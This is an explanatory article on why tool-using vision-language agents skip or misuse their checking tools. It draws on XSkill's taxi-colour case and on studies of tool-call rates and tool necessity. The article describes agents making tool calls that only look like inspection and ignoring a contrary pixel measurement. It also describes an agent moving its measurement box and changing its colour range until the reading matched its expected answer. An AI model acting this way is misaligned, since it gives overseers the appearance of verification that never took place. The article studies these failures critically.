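# Why tool-using vision-language agents answer from visual impression without checking, and whether injected procedures change this

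## What does it mean for a vision-language agent to check an answer?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It can answer a question about a photograph in one go. Developers also run such models as agents, in a loop where the model can call tools and read the results before it answers. A common tool runs Python code on the image, so an agent can enlarge or measure a small detail before answering. Agents do not always use this tool. *XSKILL* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gave the wrong colour for part of a taxi without running any code. Whether an agent checks its answers depends partly on what the model retains from an image and partly on how the loop around the model works.

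### From pixels to words

Vo's introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. An image reaches the encoder as a grid of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The usual encoder cuts this grid into small square patches, for example 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector (a long list of numbers). A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, then mixes information between the patches, so that each vector describes its patch in the context of the rest of the image. Vo calls the resulting vectors visual tokens.

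Most current models then pass the visual tokens through a projector, a component that converts them into the format the language model uses for text. As *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models cheaper to run, lays out the process, the model joins the visual tokens to the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words), reads the whole sequence in a single pass, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Write V for the visual tokens, T for the text of the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the answer Y. The probability of the whole answer is

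p(Y | V, T) = p(y₁ | V, T) × p(y₂ | V, T, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | V, T, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The same V appears in every factor, so every word is conditioned on the image, but the model does not process the pixels again while it writes. If the encoder failed to capture a detail, a longer answer will not recover it.

Encoding an image can lose fine detail. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open models Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14, then averages neighbouring patch vectors until 256 visual tokens remain. Each token therefore represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The needle of a pressure gauge in the corner of a photograph might be three pixels wide and share its square with tick marks, glare and a bit of wall. Because the encoder averages feature vectors rather than raw colours,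 a good one keeps far more detail than a blurred thumbnail would, but thin and faint things are still the most likely to be lost. Shrinking a large photograph before encoding it can also remove detail. In *HumanSightBench*, a test of visual questions that people find easy, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn against directly comparing models that received resized images with models that received the originals, because resizing may affect fine detail.

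The newest models still have trouble with such questions. The best of the eight that Su and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the 2,876 questions in at least one of three tries, and no model got above 69.2% on the questions about colour. Su and colleagues included a question only after three people had answered it correctly, and they removed questions that current models found easy. The scores therefore measure performance on hard questions and are a poor guide to how models do on the average photograph.

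*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports much higher accuracy on another set of simple questions, some with images. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try without tools. Across 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving the image, according to labels that one model assigned and another largely confirmed. The largest group involved misjudging positions, directions or paths, and reading a dial takes the same kind of judgement.

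More reasoning did little to improve answers to these visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. The score is the share of question families, each made up of four close variants, on which every attempt succeeds. This result fits the formula above, because extra reasoning gives the model more text to work from but no additional image data.

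Even when a detail survives encoding, it can be overridden by a prior, which is what a model expects from its training before it looks at the image, such as that strawberries are red. The language model computes each word from both the visual tokens and what it learned in training, so a strong prior can determine the answer when the visual evidence is weak or ambiguous. Kelly and colleagues found a related error in 8% of wrong answers, where the model missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model could make the same mistake with a gauge whose numbers run anticlockwise.

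### The agent loop

A Google announcement, *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026), says that models ordinarily process an image in "a single, static glance", after which a model that has missed a fine detail can only guess. The agent loop is meant to let the model do more than glance. It needs software around the model to supply tools, run them and feed back what they produce. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness.

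A run is one complete attempt at a task. It begins when the harness sends the model the question, the image and a description of the available tools. The model writes some reasoning, then either a final answer or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its input. The model cannot execute anything itself, so the harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the material from which the model generates its next words. If the result is a new image, the visual encoder processes it as it did the first. The model then reasons again and either makes another tool call or answers. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a run could last at most 20 turns, and the instructions allowed one tool call per turn.

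The most important tool for images is the code interpreter, which runs Python code that the model writes. Jiang and colleagues' interpreter keeps its state between calls, so an agent can crop a picture in one call and process the crop in the next. Cropping and enlarging help because they give more of the encoder's limited capacity to the cropped region. With the Gemma figures, a dial that fills a region of 224 by 224 pixels gets 16 visual tokens. If the agent crops the dial out and enlarges it to full size, it gets 256. If the original photograph was larger than the encoder's input, the crop also recovers pixels that were discarded when the photograph was first shrunk, though enlarging itself creates no new detail. Rotation helps by making sideways or upside-down text more like the text in the model's training data.

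Reading pixel values bypasses the encoder. The code returns numbers, such as the average red, green and blue values of a region, and the model receives them as text. Fu and colleagues argue that code suits agents because other software can execute it and anyone can inspect the intermediate steps. They also note that perception itself is not code. The model still has to choose which region to measure, usually from the same visual impression that the measurement is supposed to test. If it chooses the wrong region, the measurement is wrong even when the code calculates the average correctly.

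Widely used models began using image operations in their reasoning on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) described models that crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture while reasoning, and reported 95.7% accuracy on V\*, a test of finding small things in large images. The limitations it listed included redundant tool calls and basic perception mistakes that could make an answer wrong even when the tool calls were sound. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT. Google added a similar feature to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and reported that code execution improved results by 5% to 10% on most vision benchmarks.

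In nearly all of these systems, the tool call is optional. A developer first has to switch the tool on, and the model then chooses whether to use it. In a gauge-reading example from Google's developer guide *Agentic vision*, one line of the request enables code execution, and the question itself never mentions code. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* relays that those models had learned to decide for themselves when and how to use tools. According to Doshi, Gemini 3 Flash zoomed in on fine details unprompted at its launch but needed an explicit nudge to rotate an image.

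Jiang and colleagues instructed their agents to call an appropriate tool and to keep going until they were confident. But the loop accepts an answer on the first turn, and an agent that is confident after one look has already met the condition for stopping.

### Three ways to read a gauge

Suppose an agent with a code interpreter has to read a pressure gauge. The scale runs from 0 to 10 bar over an arc of 270 degrees, and the needle stands at 6.4.

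The agent looks at the photograph once and answers "6 bar". This is a direct answer, meaning a final answer given without any tool call.

An agent can call a tool without letting the result affect its answer. Suppose it crops and enlarges the dial and gets back a sharp image in which the needle is clearly past the 6. It still answers "6 bar", as it would have done whatever the crop showed. To anyone skimming the record of the run, this looks like a careful inspection.

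In a call that does check the answer, the agent crops the dial, locates the pivot and the tip of the needle, and uses code to compute the angle between the needle and the zero mark. The result is 173 degrees. Since 173/270 × 10 is about 6.4, the agent answers "6.4 bar". If the code had returned 140 degrees, the agent would have answered 5.2.

Only the last of these is a check, meaning a tool call whose result could have changed the answer and was taken into account. A check does not have to overturn anything. An agent whose first impression was 6.4, and whose measurement then confirmed it, has still checked, because a different measurement would have changed its answer. A transcript alone may not reveal whether a call was a check, so *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) swaps the returned crops for irrelevant ones and measures what changes. The paper's categories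 are slightly finer than the distinction here, because an agent can use what a crop shows and still plan its calls badly, for instance by continuing to crop long after it has reached the right answer.

Whether an answer was checked is separate from whether it is right. A direct answer can be correct, and a check can fail, for example if the agent mistakes the needle's shadow for the needle and measures its angle. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report that Google's robotics model read real instruments correctly 86% of the time without code execution and 93% of the time with it. So most readings needed no code, and a few failed even with code available. The two percentages don't show how many of the runs with code execution contained a check. The tool-call rate, the share of questions on which an agent makes at least one tool call, doesn't show this either, because it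 counts a useless crop the same as a decisive measurement.

### Skills and injection

One remedy for agents that leave their tools unused, or use them badly, is to give them a skill, which is a written procedure for a class of tasks, often with code templates. Jiang and colleagues, whose XSkill system builds skills from an agent's earlier runs, define a skill as a document containing metadata (a name, a description and a version number), a workflow and reusable tool templates. A skill for reading gauges might list steps for cropping the dial, finding both ends of the scale, locating the needle and computing the angle, and include a Python function for the cropping.

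XSkill also stores much shorter entries called experiences. Each is a tip of at most 64 words that pairs a situation with a recommended action. In one published example, the recommended action is to boost the contrast of dark or distorted images before reading small text or decimal points, and to compare the result with the original.

Injection means placing a skill or an experience in the agent's prompt. In XSkill, a model first trims the general skill document to suit the task, aiming for about 400 words. The system then adds the result to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question. In the formula, injection changes T. The added text can change the probability of every word the model writes afterward, including those in a tool call. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the skill stops having any influence once it is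 removed from the prompt.

Training adjusts a model's weights over many examples, and its effects persist whatever the prompt contains. It is expensive and has to be done separately for each model, whereas a skill is a text file that can move between models. For example, Jiang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini skills and experiences that Gemini 3 Flash had accumulated.

The agent can choose whether to follow an injected skill. XSkill introduces the skill with the words "You can use it as reference if it is relevant", and the next sentence allows the agent to try other approaches. The agent still has the full procedure in its context from the start.

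Other systems put only each skill's name and a one-line description in the prompt. The agent must choose to open the full document, usually through a tool call, to read the procedure. This saves space when there are hundreds of skills, but it adds another optional step before the check. An agent that answers "6 bar" at first glance won't open the file that explains how to measure the needle.

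## What happened when an agent was asked about a colour on a taxi?

XSkill, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes a case in which an agent answered the same question with and without measuring. The image shows a street with a partly visible taxi near the lower right corner, and the taxi has the words "GOOD GIFTING GOOD VALUES" on its side. The agent must say what colour area the second "GOOD" lies in, and the reference answer is purple. It can go wrong in finding the right word or in naming the colour behind it.

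Jiang and colleagues ran each task four times and show the second and third runs of the taxi task. Without a skill, the agent answered "red" on its first turn both times and never called a tool, although it had a code interpreter. With a skill in its prompt, it ran code both times and answered "purple".

The skill is titled "Visual Auditing and Color Forensics for Text on Surfaces". In its first workflow, the agent finds the word by reading the whole text, taking the first instance as an anchor, counting from there, and checking the neighbouring words. In the second, the agent identifies the colour by drawing a box around the background behind the word, sampling the pixels in the box with code, and naming the colour from the numbers. The skill also contains a short Python function for cropping and a warning against guessing colours by eye.

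### From three numbers to a colour name

A digital image typically stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB). Black is (0, 0, 0), pure red is (255, 0, 0), and any pixel with three equal numbers is black, grey or white. In both guided runs, the agent averaged each number over all the pixels in its box, so each measurement is one set of three numbers.

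It is hard to tell from such a triple whether a colour is purple, because bright and dark purples have quite different numbers. Hue makes this easier. It is an angle on a circle of colours, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240, magenta at 300 and red again at 360. Purple has no official limits, but most of what people call purple lies between blue and magenta or a little beyond.

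To compute the hue, let C be the largest of the three numbers minus the smallest. Then:

- if red is largest, hue = 60 × (G − B)/C, plus 360 if the result is negative;
- if green is largest, hue = 60 × (2 + (B − R)/C);
- if blue is largest, hue = 60 × (4 + (R − G)/C).

HSV describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value. Saturation is C divided by the largest number, and is close to zero for greyish colours. Value is the largest number divided by 255, and is low for dark colours. When C is small, a slight change in the numbers can change the hue a lot, so the hue of a dark grey means little. In run 3 the agent did the conversion with Python's standard *colorsys* module, which returns all three quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the hue by 360 converts it to degrees.

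The two guided runs contain three measurements. Jiang and colleagues give HSV figures only for the last, and the others follow from the formulas.

| Measurement | Mean RGB | Hue | Saturation | Value | Label in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | (34, 41, 52) | 217° | 0.35 | 0.20 | blue |
| Run 3, first box | (84, 59, 72) | 329° | 0.30 | 0.33 | undetermined |
| Run 3, second box | (54, 38, 91) | 258° | 0.58 | 0.36 | purple/violet |

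### Run 2: a blue reading and a purple answer

In run 2 the agent made one measurement, which gave red 34, green 41 and blue 52. C is therefore 52 − 34 = 18, and the hue is 60 × (4 + (34 − 41)/18), or about 217 degrees. That is a dark grey-blue, on the cyan side of pure blue. Purple is on the other side, where red is higher than green, but here red is the lowest of the three. The code labelled the colour blue, but on the next turn the agent answered that the text was in the purple area.

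An agent that had followed its own pixel measurements would have wrongly answered "blue", so those measurements do not support Jiang and colleagues' claim that the pixel analysis led to the correct answer.

The published run doesn't show why the agent answered "purple", because it goes straight from the measurement to the answer with no reasoning in between. The code also cropped the region, so the agent may have recognised the colour in the enlarged picture and disregarded the number. In that case the tool call helped, though not in the way the skill intended. Or the agent may have had purple in mind before it took the measurement, once the skill had made it look for the right "GOOD".

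The measurement was poor evidence for any colour. If the red value had been 8 levels higher, at (42, 41, 52), the hue would have been 245 degrees, which the code in run 3 would have classed as purple. The box may have landed mostly on something dark, such as a shadow. A person might well distrust this reading, but would then measure again or give a reason for setting it aside. The agent did neither in the published run.

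The box coordinates are another reason for caution, because two boxes meant to mark the background of the same word do not overlap. The coordinates are in thousandths of the image's height and width. The box in run 2 extended from 835 to 865 down the image and from 840 to 900 across, while the first box in run 3 extended from 865 to 895 down and from 800 to 870 across. The boxes only touch along an edge, so they cannot both have been centred on that background. Each covers about 0.2% of the image, so a small placement error can put the box on a different surface.

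### Run 3: moving the box

In the first measurement of run 3, red is the largest value and C is 25. The hue is 60 × (59 − 72)/25 = −31.2, or about 329 degrees after adding 360. This is about halfway between magenta and red, and because the colour is dark and greyish, one person might call it plum and another brown. The agent's code, which applied a simple threshold to the RGB values, returned "undetermined".

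The agent then moved the box and, at the same time, switched from RGB thresholds to hue, counting anything from 240 up to 300 degrees as purple or violet. The new reading was (54, 38, 91). Blue is the largest channel and exceeds the smallest by 53, so the hue is 60 × (4 + (54 − 38)/53), or 258.1 degrees, which matches the value reported in the run. The agent answered "purple".

Neither change alone would clearly have been enough. With the original box, switching to hue would have given 329 degrees, well outside the purple range. With the new box and no switch, blue would have been the largest number by far, and a simple rule might have returned "blue", as the code did in run 2. The range is also debatable. It includes pure blue, at 240 degrees, but just excludes the standard web colour named purple, (128, 0, 128), at 300. A reading of 258 is purple by most people's standards, so the odd limits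 did not cause an error here. But the range first appears in the run after the first measurement had failed to give a clear answer.

The agent was leaning towards purple before it took the measurement that it later cited as confirmation. In the appendix, Jiang and colleagues summarise this turn as the agent recognising an ambiguity and refining its approach, but the fuller transcript on their project website shows that it had already interpreted the first reading. It wrote that a colour with red highest and blue second was characteristic of "a purple / magenta hue", that simple thresholding had failed, and that it would adjust the box "to avoid reflections".

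An agent that moves its box until it gets the expected colour will find support for wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a panel is red, but reflections make one box in five read as purple. An agent that expects purple and takes one reading will be misled 20% of the time. If it tries a second, independent box whenever the first does not read purple, this rises to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. An agent that stopped at any clear colour, including red, would not favour purple. The transcript does not show which rule the agent followed, because the second box gave the colour it expected.

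Moving the box can reasonably be defended. Someone measuring paint with a colour meter who notices a reflection under the sensor should move the sensor, and nobody would call that cheating. The agent also gave reflections as its reason for moving the box before it saw the new result.

The coordinates partly support this reply. The second box covered the same columns as the first but ran from 860 to 880 down the image, so it kept the upper half of the first box, dropped the lower half and added a thin strip at the top. If the strip had the same average colour as the rest of the second box, the upper half of the first box averaged (54, 38, 91). The lower half must then have averaged (114, 80, 53), a brown, to bring the whole first box to (84, 59, 72). Whatever the strip's colour, the lower half averaged at least 96 in red and the upper half at most 72. The first box therefore covered two visibly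 different things and its average described neither, so making the box smaller was reasonable.

The arithmetic cannot show what the brown part was. If it was a reflection or lettering, the agent was right to leave it out. If it was a neighbouring panel of the taxi, the answer depends on which panel is behind the word, which a colour measurement cannot determine.

It would be easier to tell careful refinement from a search for the expected answer if the agent fixed its box from the outline of the letters before any code returned a colour. A fixed box might still catch a reflection, so it would be better to choose several small patches around the letters in advance and report every reading. If four out of five were purple, one brown reading would not matter much.

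The most direct way to test whether the second measurement in run 3 influenced the answer is to replay the run up to that point, replace (54, 38, 91) with an obvious red such as (150, 40, 40), and see whether the agent still answers "purple". Something similar happened in run 2, where the code returned a colour other than purple and the agent answered "purple" anyway. That is some reason to doubt that a contrary reading would have changed the answer in run 3, though the murky grey-blue returned in run 2 is much easier to dismiss than a bright red.

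### What the skill contributed

The skill clearly changed what the agent did. The agent answered at once in both published runs without it, but in both runs with it, the agent wrote a plan that followed the skill's steps and then ran code. This is not very surprising, since the skill lists the code interpreter and what to use it for, but it shows that text in the prompt can be enough to stop an agent from answering at first glance.

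It is less clear which part of the skill corrected the answer. Without the skill, the agent may have misjudged the colour behind the second "GOOD" or looked at the wrong "GOOD". The question would make little sense if the whole taxi were one colour, so "red" could accurately describe another part of it. Jiang and colleagues include both errors in the skill's list of pitfalls. If the agent looked at the wrong "GOOD", the steps for finding the word would have corrected the answer without the pixel sampling. Running the agent with only the first workflow, then only the second, would distinguish between the two explanations.

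The steps for finding the word also contain a hint. The model that adapts XSkill's general skill document to each task also receives the test image. Its instructions call for a reusable guide with placeholders instead of details from the image. Yet the adapted skill gives the example that "VALUES" follows the second "GOOD", which is specific to this taxi. This helps the agent find the word, which is half of the task, but the skill does not mention the answer, purple.

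The adapting model also looked at the question and the image and selected guidance that called for measuring the colour. The agent had failed to make this choice on its own, and it then received a prompt in which the choice had already been made. A fixed skill, written by someone who had never seen the taxi, would leave more of the decision to the agent.

It is also unclear how much of the colour procedure came from earlier experience. Jiang and colleagues publish one example of a general skill document, generated by Gemini 3 Flash. It covers financial documents, circuits, gauges, medical charts and sports scenes, and includes a function for cropping and rotating images but no procedure for identifying a colour from its pixels. The taxi runs may have used a different document. If they used this one, the colour procedure must have come from the short experiences that XSkill also retrieves,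 or from the adapting model. If it came from the adapting model, the improvement would be due less to accumulated skills than to having a second model reason about the task first.

### How far one question goes

The taxi case is a single question that Jiang and colleagues chose to illustrate their system. They show two of the four runs and do not report how the other two went. Their listed experimental settings also include some randomness in the model's output, so repeated runs of the same agent can differ.

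The published runs would be weak evidence about accuracy even if they were a random sample. Two of the four answers shown are right, and both come from runs with the skill. If the skill made no difference, both right answers would still come from the runs with the skill one time in six by chance. The change in behaviour is easier to believe, because the agent repeats the skill's steps in its plan and writes that the skill is guiding it.

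Neither the appendix nor the project website names the model used in the taxi runs. Jiang and colleagues used four models in their main experiments (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini) and two open Qwen models in a further test. All six date from 2025, and some gained much more from XSkill than others, so it matters which one answered "red".

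## How often do agents skip the tools they have, and do they know when they need them?

The agent that answered "red" about the taxi had a code interpreter but did not use it. One question cannot show how common this is. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, counted how often a model used its tools on several hundred questions, most of them designed so that answering from habit gives the wrong answer.

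### Familiar things with one detail changed

Vo and colleagues' test, VLMBias, alters one detail of subjects that models know well. An Adidas logo gets a fourth stripe, a chicken gets a third leg, and a chessboard loses a piece. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", so the wording does not push the model towards the usual number. Five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the test images, and 75.70% of their answers were the habitual ones the researchers had predicted.

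Two of the seven tasks differ slightly from the others. The patterned grids are new designs in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours, so the habit comes from the image itself. Half of the optical illusions are unaltered originals with yes-or-no questions, so a model that gives the textbook answer scores about 50% on that task.

The models in that comparison had no tools. Vo and colleagues also gave the questions to o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could crop, enlarge and process the images with Python. They compared its answers with those o4-mini gave without tools on the same images.

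| Task | Tool-call rate | Accuracy where it called a tool | Accuracy overall, tools available | Accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 39.56% | 8.33% | 3.30% | 0.00% |
| Logos | 10.87% | 68.75% | 15.63% | 13.24% |
| Flags | 38.75% | 60.00% | 21.57% | 18.75% |
| Chess pieces | 37.50% | 75.00% | 51.04% | 53.12% |
| Game boards | 26.79% | 53.33% | 14.06% | 5.36% |
| Optical illusions | 6.82% | 76.47% | 52.08% | 50.38% |
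| Patterned grids | 47.32% | 19.23% | 17.86% | 21.43% |
| Mean of the seven tasks | 29.66% | 51.59% | 25.08% | 23.18% |

Averaged across tasks, o4-mini answered directly, without calling a tool, about 70% of the time. It was quickest on the illusions, averaging 2.27 seconds, and called a tool on only 6.82% of them. Because the illusions are also the largest task, the tool-call rate over all 928 questions is about 26%, lower than the mean across tasks.

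Mean accuracy was 1.9 percentage points higher with tools. This small gain may not come entirely from the tools, because Vo and colleagues tested the model with tools in ChatGPT and without them through the API, and the two can differ in other ways, such as their system prompts.

### Why 51.59% is not what tools would achieve elsewhere

On the questions where o4-mini called a tool, its accuracy was 51.59%, about twice its overall figure. Vo and colleagues conclude that "tools are highly effective when used" and that the low rate of use limited the model's performance. But the model chose when to call a tool, and it may have chosen questions that it would have answered correctly anyway.

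The chess task suggests that o4-mini often called tools on questions it could already answer. The task has 96 questions, so the table's percentages can be converted to counts. Without tools, o4-mini got 51 right. With tools available, it called one on 36 questions and got 27 right, then answered the other 60 directly and got 22 right. Its accuracy was 75% when it called a tool, but its total of 49 was two lower than without tools. Unless o4-mini was for some reason much worse at answering directly in ChatGPT, many of those 27 were questions it could already handle.

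The results on the animal questions suggest the opposite. o4-mini answered 110 of the 182 questions directly and got all of them wrong. It used tools on the other 72 and got 6 right. Even with a tool call, the model still had to count the legs by eye if the code only enlarged them. It called tools most often on the patterned grids, where it was less accurate with tools than without them.

The 51.59% figure is also an average of seven task averages, so about 15 questions about logos count as much as 72 about animals. Pooling all the questions on which o4-mini called a tool lowers the figure to roughly 39%. To find out how tools would affect results on the questions o4-mini answered directly, an experimenter would have to pick questions at random and require a tool call on them.

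### Confident, consistent and wrong

Vo and colleagues attribute the skipped tools to overconfidence. In an experiment meant mainly to check that their results were stable, they ran o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on every question, without tools, and asked the models after each answer how confident they were. The models' mean accuracy was 17.89%, but their mean stated confidence was 91.25%. Claude was the less accurate of the two, at 16.23%, and the more confident, at 97.77%.

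The models also tended to repeat their answers across the five runs. On average, 92.79% of the answers to a question agreed with the most frequent one, but only 26.55% of questions got a correct answer in any run. Disagreement between runs is a common sign that a model is guessing, but someone who asked these models the same question five times would usually have seen five identical answers and might reasonably have been reassured.

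Overconfidence could plausibly explain why models skip tools, but the two results come from separate experiments. A more direct test would record a model's confidence on each question and check whether it skips its available tools more often when it is more confident. The confidence a model states after answering may also differ from what led it to answer without a tool.

These models are now outdated, but a newer one has the same problem. In a later version of their paper, Vo and colleagues added GPT-5, which scored 30.72% without tools. It answered 84.72% of the chess questions correctly but only 4.76% of those about animals.

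### Rates for newer models

Models released since then call tools far more often, at least in tests built around tools. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave models 680 problems and 32 operations from OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a different set of models nine tools, including zooming, locating objects, web search and a coding agent, and tested them on 22 existing benchmarks. The table shows some results from both.

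| Model | Test | Tool-call rate | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VTC-Bench | 65.4% | 24.3% | 33.8% |
| o4-mini | VTC-Bench | 76.6% | 31.2% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | VTC-Bench | 86.6% | 35.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | VTC-Bench | 93.2% | 46.5% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | VTC-Bench | 94.0% | 44.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | VTC-Bench | 94.3% | 36.0% | 40.7% |
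| GPT-6 Luna | OpenVLHarness | 74.7% | 57.9% | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenVLHarness | 95.2% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenVLHarness | 97.4% | 70.7% | 77.0% |

The o4-mini row suggests that these rates are not fixed traits of a model. The model called a tool on about 30% of the questions in VLMBias but 77% in VTC-Bench. Many VTC-Bench images are hazy, dark, rotated or blurred, so they visibly need repair, whereas a logo with four stripes looks like an ordinary logo. Zhu and colleagues also described every tool in detail and used the stronger of two prompts about tool use. Either the images or the instructions could lead a model that usually skips its tools to call them often, and their results cannot separate the two effects.

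The tool-call rate also does not predict how much a model gains from tools. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the models listed for VTC-Bench and the largest gain, 9.6 points. GPT-5.2 made an average of 13 calls per problem, but only about 17% of them were among the steps that led to its answer. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both called tools on more than 90% of problems over the whole test. On the 90 colour problems, Pro rose from 37.8% to 50.0% with tools, while Flash stayed at 40.0%.

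Smaller models still skip tools often. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues analysed, GPT-6 Luna answered 25.3% of questions without calling a tool and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 28.9% without one, compared with 2.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.2% for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. All four models called tools on nearly every question about counting or locating objects. The smaller models mostly skipped them on spatial reasoning and on general questions about images, which include tests of whether a model reports things that are not there.

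Some of the skipped calls caused failures. Zhou and colleagues used another model, Kimi K3, to diagnose 9,893 failed runs of Qwen3-VL-8B, and its labels matched human ones in 92 of 100 sampled cases. By these labels, a missing tool call was the main cause of 49% of the failures in tasks that required searching for information.

An agent with a high tool-call rate can also fail to use the tool it needs. GPT-6 Astra called some tool on 97.4% of questions, but it used the coding agent, the tool for calculations on the data, on only about 4%. It most often used a tool that finds named objects and marks them on the image. That tool is useful for counting sheep, but an agent that used it to locate the word on the taxi and then judged the colour by eye would still count as a tool user. Tool preferences also vary by developer. In *AgentVista* (2026), a test of agents on realistic visual tasks, OpenAI's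 GPT-5 models relied most on the code interpreter, often to crop images, while Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models called web search most.

### Do the calls go to the questions that need them?

A model doesn't need to call a tool when it can answer without one, so a fairer test compares each model's calls with its own ability. In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had each model answer every question five times without tools. They counted a question as easy for that model if at least four answers were right, and as hard if at most one was. They then made tools optional and recorded when the model called one.

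If h is the tool-call rate on hard questions and e the rate on easy ones, their score for adaptiveness is the mean of h and 1 − e, which can be rewritten as

score = 50% + (h − e)/2

A model scores 50% if it always calls a tool, never calls one, or decides at random. Its score differs from 50% only if it calls tools at different rates on hard and easy questions.

Four open models trained to use visual tools stayed close to 50%. DeepEyesV2 called a tool in nearly every run, whether the question was hard (99.7%) or easy (99.4%). Metis called tools slightly more often on hard questions than on easy ones (32.6% against 27.3%). Thyme and CodeV called them less often on hard questions than on easy ones, Thyme in 4.3% of runs against 7.1% and CodeV in 14.8% against 22.5%. Beacon, which Wang and colleagues trained to call tools when it needs them, did better but still called them in 77.1% of runs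 on easy questions, against 94.8% on hard ones.

Other work on open models describes the same mismatch in the form of unnecessary tool calls. *Act Wisely* (2026), the paper behind Metis, uses the term "blind tool-use reasoning" for an agent calling a tool when direct reasoning would be enough. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), models often called tools on questions they could already solve, while questions they got wrong without tools often stayed wrong.

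The wording of a question can matter as much as its difficulty. Vo and colleagues tested two Molmo models, which can point at objects by writing their coordinates and then count the points. Pointing is built into the models, but they decide when to use it, as they would with a tool. They pointed 38.87% of the time when asked "How many legs does this animal have?" and similar questions. When questions about the same images began with "Count", they pointed 63.18% of the time, although the need to look carefully was the same, and their accuracy rose from 29.49% to 45.29%.

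The results for the GPT-6 models are more hopeful. GPT-6 Astra tended to use the coding agent and the zoom tool on questions that were hard for it. Without tools, it got 70.7% of all questions right in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, but only 44.0% of those where it later chose the coding agent and 51.6% of those where it chose to zoom in. However, it may only have recognised types of question. A model can learn that a request for a distance in metres calls for a calculation without being able to tell whether its answer to a particular question is likely to be wrong.

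### Between knowing and doing

A model that skips a tool it needs may have failed to detect the need, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tried to distinguish these cases in text-only language models. They split the decision into two stages. The model first forms an internal estimate of whether it needs a tool, then turns that estimate into a tool call or a direct answer.

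They defined need separately for each model. The model answered each question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its output, and was counted as needing a tool for that question if it got any of the ten answers wrong. This test is strict, because a model that is right 95% of the time on a question still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The models could call a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Cheng and colleagues then compared when the models needed a tool with when they called one. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

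| Model | Arithmetic: needed a tool, did not call | Arithmetic: did not need one, called | TruthfulQA: needed a tool, did not call | TruthfulQA: did not need one, called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% | 60% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 14% | 57% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 31% | 74% | 17% |

The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. No single bias explains these errors. Qwen3-8B used the calculator too often and the search tool too rarely. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often on problems it could solve reliably (31%) than on those it could not (25%). Wang and colleagues found the same reversal in Thyme and CodeV.

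To look inside the first stage, Cheng and colleagues used probes. As a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from the hidden state whether the model needed a tool, and another to predict whether it was about to call one.

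The need probe did well on arithmetic and less well on TruthfulQA, while the call probe did well on both. Pushing the hidden state along the call probe's direction reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, so this direction does influence whether the model calls a tool. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles at the last word of the question, in the late layers that determine what the model writes next. A change along the need direction would therefore barely change the call signal.

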